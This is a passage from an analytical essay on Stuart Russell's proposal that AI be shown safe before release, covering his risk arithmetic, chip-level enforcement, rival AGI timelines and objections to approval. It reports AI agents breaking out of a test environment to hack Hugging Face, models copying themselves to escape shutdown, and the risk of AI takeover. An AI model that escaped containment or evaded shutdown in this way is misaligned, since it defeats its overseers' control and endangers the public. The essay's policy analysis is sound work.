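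Russell told the Senate twice that red lines are necessary but not sufficient, and that a system could satisfy all of them and still do harm. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Handelsblatt about the European Union's AI Act, on which he had advised the early drafting team. He said that people hadn't had a clear idea then of what makes regulation effective, and that rules are effective only if obeying them necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. By his own account, red lines don't meet that standard and need another requirement alongside them, for which he proposes the risk threshold.

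Red lines might still do a lot of good indirectly. Russell expects them to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable. To prove that a model will never copy itself, a company would have to understand the model far better than anyone did when he proposed the rule. That knowledge should also help with dangers the red lines don't cover.

### One in 100 million

In the December 2025 newspaper interview, Russell said that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

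He didn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a 10 per cent chance of extinction is spread evenly over ten years, with a chance *p* in each year, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − *p*)^10, which has to equal 0.9. That makes *p* about 1 per cent, which is a million times one in 100 million. The choice of period makes a large difference, as the second row below shows.

| Chance of extinction | Period | Chance per year | Multiple of the one-in-100-million target |
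|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | about 1% | about 1 million |
| 10% | 100 years | about 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| 25% | 10 years | about 2.8% | about 3 million |
| 0.01% | 10 years | about 0.001% | about 1,000 |

Russell's range therefore fits a 10 per cent risk spread over ten to 100 years, assuming the looser end of his target, one in 100 million. Using the stricter end, one in a billion, makes every multiple ten times larger.

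Russell's figures vary between occasions. Koch reports that in Munich Russell compared one in 100 million with the one in ten that some company heads acknowledge, and said that we are off by a factor of 10 million. The first figure is a yearly chance and the second is a total, so the factor is correct only if the whole 10 per cent falls within a single year. Koch also gives the acceptable yearly chance of a meltdown as one in a million, ten times the figure in the December interview. Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level for extinction would "presumably" be zero, but no evidence could show that a system meets that standard.

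The target is reasonable given how many lives are at stake. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million annual chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. A 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million. Russell's standard is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the one he cites for a meltdown, although a meltdown would kill a tiny fraction as many people and leave survivors to learn from it. He makes a similar point with an aeroplane that the whole human race boards and that never lands. It has to work for ever, he said, "having never been tried or tested before".

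### Where the 10 to 25 per cent comes from

The other half of the comparison, the risk estimates from AI company leaders, is much less firm. The December interview attributes estimates of 25 per cent to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent to Elon Musk and 10 per cent to Sundar Pichai of Google. These are for the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, which could mean much less than extinction. Yet Russell told Handelsblatt that the companies themselves give a chance of 10, 20, 25 or in some cases 50 per cent that humanity dies out. When the interviewer queried the 50, Russell cited Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, whose estimate of 5 to 50 per cent is wide enough to suggest that he doesn't really know.

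Neither interview gives a time period or a method for any of these figures. An engineer can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a chief executive who says 25 per cent is reporting a feeling. He may also have reasons to pick a high number, which makes the technology sound powerful, or a low one, which reassures investors. So "a million times too dangerous" shouldn't be read as a measurement.

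But Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. If the company heads overestimate the risk a thousandfold, the true figure is 0.01 per cent over ten years, which is still about a thousand times his limit. Present development meets his target only if the chance of extinction over the next decade is below about one in ten million, and hardly anyone could justify that much confidence about a technology they don't understand. A critic would do better to dispute the target, or to deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on extinction by AI. Russell partly agrees with the second objection. Stellar Moments reports his view that quantitative risk assessment remains impossible while nobody understands how the models work, though he considers that a reason to withhold approval.

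### Whether company heads want governments to step in

Russell says the people running AI companies would welcome being stopped. "Privately, they will say, 'I wish I could stop'," he told NDTV at the February summit, adding that only Amodei had said so publicly. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he also named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and said both would stop only if everyone else did. He interprets such remarks as "signaling to the government" that it should broker an agreement or impose control.

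Russell reasons that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If a company stops while its rivals keep going, it loses its business and its investors replace the chief executive. If its rivals stop, it can win the whole market by carrying on. Each company therefore races whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody raced. A rule that binds everyone would let each company be cautious without losing out to its rivals. One chief executive, whom Russell won't name, told him that governments will not act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster is the best they can hope for.

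The private remarks that Russell relays without names are weak evidence, because nobody else can check them or ask exactly what the speakers would accept. The companies' public record is mixed. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models, Russell told a World Economic Forum podcast that OpenAI's Sam Altman had essentially agreed that governments should enforce strict safety criteria. Later that year Google, in a document quoted by Fortune, said that self-regulation was vital but not enough, and asked for rules "proportionately tailored" to the risks. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction but not the later letter on superintelligence that Russell signed. Russell complains that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate the European AI Act". A chief executive can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and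 still fight each rule that a government proposes. Russell's evidence supports his claim that chief executives want such a rule, but it gives little reason to expect their companies to help pass a law.

### Enforcement

In principle, an ordinary commercial model that crosses a red line comes off the market at once, and the provider may be fined. Russell would add liability for harm, which tech companies have long disclaimed in their user agreements (he mentions a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5). A company that can be sued needs insurance, and insurers demand safety procedures before providing it. He reports that Berkeley's economists consider liability "probably the most powerful lever". But liability can't replace approval before release for the worst cases, because nobody could sue after human extinction.

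Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and change it. In December 2023 Russell proposed that every copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. In the same statement he called it "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from open models, and people who can do that could presumably remove the shutdown code too. He had already told the Senate in July that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible.

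This is why Russell turns to hardware. Copying a program costs nothing, but only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants to replace machines that run any program not known to be malicious with machines that run only programs known to be safe. He described two stages.

In the first, an authorised producer signs each piece of software. The producer computes a short fingerprint of the program and locks it with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to confirm that the fingerprint is genuine and fits the program. If anyone alters a single character, the check fails. Web browsers do something similar. A signature shows who approved the software but not whether it is safe, so this method relies on the people who hold the keys to approve only safe software.

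In the second stage, the software carries its own mathematical proof of safety. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick, and the chip would only need to check it. Russell prefers this version because it doesn't require a central authority to decide who may publish software. The idea, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s, and he admitted in 2023 that developers hadn't widely adopted it.

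This scheme is hard to apply to language models. The program that runs one is fairly short, and someone might well prove that it never accesses memory it shouldn't. But the model's output depends on billions of parameters, which the program loads as data. A proof about the program doesn't show whether the model will give instructions for making a nerve agent. The chip would also need a proof about the parameters, which is far harder to produce. New chips would also do nothing about the ones already in use. Russell calls the switch "a huge lift", though he says the hardware architects and security experts he has consulted are reasonably optimistic.

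In November 2026, according to Daily Baltic, Russell warned that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons. He again proposed that manufacturers build a lock that nobody can remove into chips. He also wants a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents, based on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model can't decipher, disable or escape by copying itself without the code.

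Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, shares Russell's concern that open models are reaching malicious groups faster than policymakers are responding. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the pressing danger is instead AI that improves itself without limit. danielms thinks governments should stop frontier development first, because open models aren't capable enough to improve themselves this way and the smaller labs that use them lack the computing power. This doesn't really answer Russell, because a model far too weak to improve itself could still help someone make a pathogen. But it does expose a gap in a rule about release, since a company could lose control of a model it never intended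 to release.

The timing of approval matters most for open models. If a company finds that its chatbot gives advice on biological weapons, it can switch the service off the same day. But once people have downloaded an open model's parameters, neither the company nor a regulator can get them back.

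## Why others think present methods are enough, or nearly so

How urgently governments need a rule on release depends partly on how close AGI is. Several people who build or study the most capable models think it is much closer than Russell does, and the president of OpenAI thinks it is already here.

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He expects that in a few years people will date the arrival of AGI to around the time of Astra's release.

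Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself isn't officially calling Astra AGI, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't either. The usual definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The best argument that Astra comes close to AGI is that it can use ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Developers used to build a separate connection for each program an AI system had to work with. A model that can use a browser, a spreadsheet or a circuit-design package without one can attempt almost any job that people do at a computer. OpenAI credits the advance to years of investment in training on text, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment, and says that its largest training run so far produced Astra. If Astra is AGI,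 present methods were enough and Russell is wrong that AGI needs several breakthroughs.

But the results in the launch post mostly compare Astra with other AI models, and the charter requires a comparison with people across the economy. Much of that economy is nursing, building, cooking and driving, which Astra can't do.

### Which AGI?

Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing, according to a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

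Altman's remark appears in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), for which Information Age also asked two Australian specialists about Astra. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

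Walsh may well prove right, but Brockman could still be right under the charter's definition, which covers only economically valuable work. Other definitions fall in between. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, defines AGI by the ability to learn. Astra nearly completed its latest test, but ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". A World Economic Forum council on AGI uses a lower bar, limited to work on computers, and one of the council's organisers said early in 2026 that some systems already met it to some extent.

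| Whose definition | What AGI must do | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum council | Perform tasks that need human-like thinking in a range of digital settings | Any physical skill |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, largely on its own | Unpaid abilities, and a large minority of paid ones |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Skills it has not yet had occasion to learn |
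| Russell | At least equal people in every dimension | Nothing that people have |

So the dispute over whether AGI "has arrived" is largely about what the term means. The disagreement over forecasts goes beyond definitions, because several forecasters use a standard about as high as Russell's and still expect a machine to meet it soon.

### Amodei's case for scaling

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the clearest example. In a January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarised, he wrote that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" could be two years away. He often describes the goal as "a country of geniuses in a data center".

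In the February interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In his view, clever new methods don't "matter very much", and only about seven things do: the amount of computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical measures that keep the numbers stable.

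Amodei's main evidence is that training on broader data produced general ability once before. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a fairly narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, roughly performing a statistical regression that nobody had taught it. He expects the same from reinforcement learning, which companies first applied to mathematics contests, then to programming, and now to many other tasks. He thinks that as the range of tasks widens, models will get better at tasks outside it.

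Patel raised an objection with Amodei that is close to Russell's. He said a machine that learned as people do wouldn't need specially built practice environments to master Excel. Amodei granted that there is "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed that it doesn't matter, because he sees a model's training as partly a substitute for human evolution.

Events at the end of 2025 supported Amodei's view. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would need a major new ability before they worked well, such as learning continuously on the job. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take a decade to make agents work. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was completing substantial software projects and Karpathy had changed his mind. As far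 as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, and agents had improved because more data and computing power made each step more reliable.

Small gains in a model's reliability at each step can make its progress on long tasks look sudden. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Even if Russell is right that scaling makes failures rarer without removing their cause, making them rarer is enough for many purposes.

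Amodei puts the chance of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90 per cent. He attributes about 5 per cent to the risk of disasters, such as a war over Taiwan's chip factories, and another 5 per cent to the risk that AI fails to master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Russell's objection is also strongest for these tasks, so the two men agree on where the method is most likely to fail but disagree about how likely that is. Amodei says that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to the others.

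### When AI does the research

Scaling has a cost problem. Amodei says that performance on many tasks improves in proportion to the logarithm of training, which means that each equal gain takes, say, ten times as much training as the one before. Companies can't keep paying for that indefinitely. Much of the confidence in short timescales therefore comes from a second argument, that AI will speed up the research that makes AI better. It has four steps:

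1. Building a better model takes engineering (writing code, running the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them).
2. Present models already do much of the engineering and some of the research.
3. They therefore help produce a better model sooner, and that model does more of the work on its successor.
4. At some point the models also choose what to work on, and the process no longer needs people.

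Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports the second step with the company's own records. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. Its research staff estimated that their output had risen about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

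Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score it, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

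Choosing what to work on is the last part of the research that people still do, and the evidence that models can do it is weak. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 gave a better answer than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for its best model five months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

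Even if people keep only this last part, the speed-up could be large. If choosing directions takes a tenth of the total effort, research could go at most ten times faster, even with machines doing everything else instantly. Amodei accepts that parts of the loop are hard to automate, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January he mentioned chip manufacturing and the time a model takes to train. He concluded that the loop could take a few years to close but found it hard to see how it could take longer.

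Whether the process then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, and every round makes research twice as fast. If each round needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory an endless series of rounds fits into four years. If each round needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months, and progress slows down even though the researchers are faster. Anthropic's figures measure the speed of the work, not how quickly it gets harder, so they can't show which case applies.

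Anthropic answers people who think progress needs new ideas by saying that AI "is rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments". In its account, big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers enlarge something, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that Claude does well. This doesn't answer Russell, who can agree that most progress is incremental and still hold that AGI requires one or more of the rare big ideas. Anthropic partly concedes this. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement, and it describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, in which progress stalls until someone replaces the transformer.

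A better reply is that machines might find the missing ideas themselves. A new way of learning is easier to test than most scientific theories, because a researcher can train a small model with it and see whether the model learns faster. Agents could try thousands of candidates in the time a person takes to try ten. Russell could then be right about the weakness of present methods, but his view would be less reassuring, because machines might make the several breakthroughs in a short time. The obvious objection is that a method that works on small models may fail on large ones, as in Anthropic's own experiment.

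### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano gives the most alarming forecast of this kind. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, previously led AI safety work for the US government, and helped invent the training from human feedback that turned language models into usable chatbots. He joined OpenAI's board shortly before the interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026) on 16 November, but spoke as a private citizen. If developers don't slow down, he said, there is "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year". By superintelligence he means systems that could overthrow a government, and that are so much better than people at almost everything that we would have little chance of competing with or controlling them.

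He expects this to happen through a rapid version of the feedback loop, and he thinks people would probably lose control during it. He put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity in the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and considerably higher if companies go at full speed without precautions. His estimate specifies a period, unlike those from company heads that Russell quotes, but losing control of the world isn't necessarily the same as extinction.

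Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a judgement, and it leaves a two-thirds chance that nothing of the kind happens by late 2027. It is not far from Russell's guess of a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs come before investors give up. The two disagree about whether present methods lead to AGI, but someone deciding how hard to prepare would do much the same on either view. Christiano also agrees with Russell that nobody has a reliable way to control the AI that might come. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out how to do it during the explosion.

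### One or two missing ingredients

Among the heads of the leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has the view closest to Russell's. On stage with Amodei in Davos in January 2026, he kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 per cent chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought "there may be one or two missing ingredients".

Hassabis thinks AI still lacks the ability to come up with a good question or a new theory, which he calls the highest level of scientific creativity and much harder than answering someone else's question. He also said that a computer can check a proof or a program at once, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. A feedback loop that runs quickly in software could therefore run slowly in the natural sciences. Hassabis said this eight months before Astra. His "one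 or two" and Russell's "major breakthroughs" describe much the same situation, but Hassabis expects his own field to supply what is missing within a few years, while Russell doesn't think anyone can say when it will come.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on threats to humanity's survival, expects a longer wait. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. His definition is demanding, requiring systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and science and technology moving twice as fast as before. He thinks using AI to do AI research probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible and can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

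Ord thinks the outcome depends on what kind of work remains. If progress is mostly hill climbing, which means making small changes to the present design and keeping those that help, then machines can probably do it and growth could be explosive. But progress may require rare creative ideas, such as the original proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units, and he sees no sign so far that models can produce them. He gives the example of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Before then, people lacked the concepts to ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, so a system that could prove any statement it was given would not have helped them.

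Ord argues separately that even after a breakthrough, a superintelligence would need time to become ready for some jobs. He compares one trained in a data centre to the most brilliant graduate who ever lived, who would get any entry-level job but wouldn't be ready to run Apple. That takes knowledge of the company, relationships and experience of events that haven't happened yet. He estimates that becoming ready could take anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This delay matters more for the economy than for Russell's fears, because an inexperienced system might still be able to break into computers or design a virus.

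Christiano and Ord set nearly the same standard, so different definitions can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Ord's even chance by 2038 works out to about 6 per cent a year if the chance is the same each year, and Christiano's figure for the coming year is more than five times that. Some of the difference may reflect what happened between July and November, but most of it probably comes from disagreement over the question Ord identifies, whether the remaining work is hill climbing.

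### LeCun's doubts without Russell's alarm

Yann LeCun rejects present methods more firmly than Russell does. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping develop deep learning. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs, and that he considers language models a dead end.

A world model, in LeCun's sense, is a system that learns how the physical world behaves and predicts what an action will do to it. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026, in Chinese) reports his case from a talk in Seoul on 12 October. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a new job without training. He concludes that language is easy for machines and reality is hard, because predicting the next word works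 well for the predictable sequences of programming and mathematics, but most events in the world are much less predictable. At the end of November, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026, in Chinese) reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

LeCun has often backed this up with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, since most of what a child sees is repetitive and children born blind grow up perfectly intelligent. It is also hard to reconcile with Russell's argument that machines need far more examples than people do. By LeCun's account, a small child has taken in as much data as the model, and the problem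 is that the model's data is the wrong kind. If he is right, large amounts of video might supply a good part of what is missing, and many people would call that scaling.

The two disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. She asked about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly built test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

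Russell could accept that description and draw the opposite conclusion, since a machine that does exactly what it was asked is what he calls the King Midas problem. Better test environments would help with present agents, but LeCun's answer doesn't cover how to contain a system more capable than the people who built its environment. LeCun's low opinion of language models is no reason for calm in the long run either, since he has founded a company to make the breakthrough he says they lack.

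Gary Marcus argued alongside Russell in 2023 that deep learning had serious limits, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance, though not proof of AGI, and said he doubts the world is ready. He was pleased by ARC Prize's finding that Astra, while playing an unfamiliar game, wrote itself compact notes in a code-like shorthand, with rules for how the objects behaved. He felt vindicated because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind.

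Amodei could claim the same result for scaling if the shorthand simply emerged from more training. They would then be arguing over what counts as a breakthrough, a term almost as loosely defined as AGI. Whether anyone at OpenAI had to think of something new to get Astra to do this is a factual question. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works, so people outside the company can't answer it.

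## Why others oppose pre-release approval, or want more than that

People who agree that AI could do serious harm still disagree about when anyone should be able to stop it. Russell wants it shown to be safe before release. Some of his opponents would rather deal with harm later, where it happens, or leave it to the courts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants outside inspectors on site while a company is still training a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants an international halt to the training of more powerful models.

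### Resilience instead of gatekeeping

Resilience here means society's ability to block attacks, limit the damage from those that succeed, and recover. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so although they don't object to making models safer, they don't want everyone's safety to depend on what a model refuses to do.

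Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that whether an AI system's output does harm often depends on how someone uses it, and the model doesn't have that information. For example, either a bank or a thief might want a polite email asking customers to confirm their account details. A company that had to prove its model never helps with this kind of fraud would have to stop it from writing ordinary business letters.

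The email provider is better placed, because it can see that the sender registered the address yesterday and has written to 50,000 strangers. The bank can hold the first payment to a new account for a day. These defences work whether the email came from an approved model, an unapproved one or a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that will overcome every obstacle. If AI's effects arrive only as fast as hospitals, banks and ministries change their habits, people have time to notice harm and respond. Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

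They concede that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they worry about rules that protect existing arrangements for their own sake. They mention the resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. They also discuss medicines, one of Russell's models for AI regulation. If clinical trials delay drugs that AI helped discover, they would ask how to speed up the trials instead of treating the current process as fixed.

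But resilience takes a long time to build, and nobody in particular has to build it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American power, water and similar systems are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard those systems. Resilience also works best against frequent, fairly small harms such as fraud, because defenders learn from each attack. It can't help after human extinction, and it would help less against an engineered virus, which could infect millions of people before anyone had a vaccine.

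Supporters of resilience can answer that approval fails too, and that a society relying on it alone would have no defence once a dangerous model gets out. This is a good reason to have both. If approval stops 90 per cent of attacks and defences elsewhere independently stop 90 per cent of the rest, 1 per cent succeed, compared with 10 per cent under either alone. Kapoor and colleagues themselves favour a broad mix of measures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework also combined duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological and other threats.

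### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects that approval would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", the economists' term for a regulator ending up serving the industry it oversees.

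His argument is about fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million per model, they add 1 per cent to the cost of a model that a large company spent $1 billion developing. For a small firm that spends $100,000 adapting an existing model to read insurance claims, they multiply the cost by about 100. The large company also needs approval for only one family of models, which it sells to everybody, while smaller firms make a "long tail of small custom models".

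Exempting companies well behind the frontier would answer most of this objection. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, as the technology commentator Michael Parekh explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), so Sacks's example doesn't fit the proposal he was attacking. It is a better objection to Russell, who would ask every provider to show that its AI is safe. But an exemption would also leave out smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about those too, especially the ones users can download and alter.

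Open-weight models are the hardest case for pre-release approval. If a developer must show that a model will never help with a biological weapon, no open model with the relevant knowledge can pass, because any user can remove its safeguards. Russell would regard that as the rule working properly. Open-source advocates think the rule would ban a whole way of developing software and leave the market to a few companies that keep their models private.

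Sacks had defended open models in July, during an argument about whether Chinese developers had stolen American intellectual property. He said that treating their models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). That dispute wasn't about safety approval, but requiring approval would raise a similar problem for the American companies, which would have to either wait for a Chinese developer to apply or take responsibility for the safety of a model they hadn't trained.

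Sacks would rely on product liability instead of pre-release approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under that approach, no official has to predict what a model will do, no company has to wait for permission, and the company that knows most about the product decides how careful to be. He also thinks the danger is smaller than others say. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

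Liability is weak even against disasters far short of extinction, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and it would gain by going ahead for a profit of $20 billion. Insurance helps only if someone will insure the whole $10 trillion. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and he doesn't want compliance with the rules to protect a company from being sued, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

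Some people who favour regulation share the worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He also points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. A regulator with its own testers and budget would address Noah's and Karpf's concerns better than having no regulator.

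### The race with China

In June, Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If approval delayed American research by three months with every new model, and China had no such rule, the lead would be gone after two or three models.

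Requiring approval before release sets a company back less in the race than Sacks suggests, because the company can go on building its next model while a regulator examines the last one. Customers get each model three months late, but the delays don't accumulate. The company does lose some revenue, and perhaps what it would have learned from customers. Because development continues during the review, the requirement also does little to slow the race down.

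Russell replies that everyone loses no matter who builds AGI first, because nobody knows how to control such a system, including the country that builds it. If so, there is no advantage in getting there first, but this doesn't quite show that one country should wait alone. Suppose AGI is equally likely to escape control whoever builds it. If the United States stops and China doesn't, Americans face the same chance of disaster, and China gets the benefits if things go well. Waiting alone makes sense only if it makes disaster less likely, for example if rivals then hurry less or agree to wait too.

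Russell's reply is much stronger as an argument for a treaty. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but two governments that both believe AGI would escape its makers' control gain nothing by cheating, and each would rather wait as long as the other waits. They would still need a way to check on each other. The bargain also fails if one government thinks its own engineers can keep control, so it depends heavily on whether Beijing and Washington believe Russell's warning that they can't.

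Amodei uses the competition argument against a pause but not against slowing down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast was reckless. He wants to keep restricting exports to China while negotiating with it about safety. By November he was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

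### What a check at release misses

A model exists for some time before the public gets it. The company trains it, tests it and usually lets its own staff use it, often with access to things no customer would have, such as the company's code and large amounts of computing power.

Some dangers arise before release. A rule about release wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested. Someone who steals a model's parameters can release the model without the regulator's approval. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

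A model's discoveries can also matter before anyone outside the company can use it. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that alarmed cryptographers formed an emergency review group. Anthropic chose to disclose the discovery, but a less scrupulous company could keep a practical attack for its own use without releasing any model.

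The most serious gap concerns AI that helps build better AI. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This work happens inside the company. A developer could build several generations of models in private and apply for approval only when it had one far more capable than any the regulator had seen, or never apply.

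Refusing approval might even make this worse, because a company that couldn't sell its model would still own it and would have a strong reason to use it internally. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those models would still be legal under a rule that covered only release.

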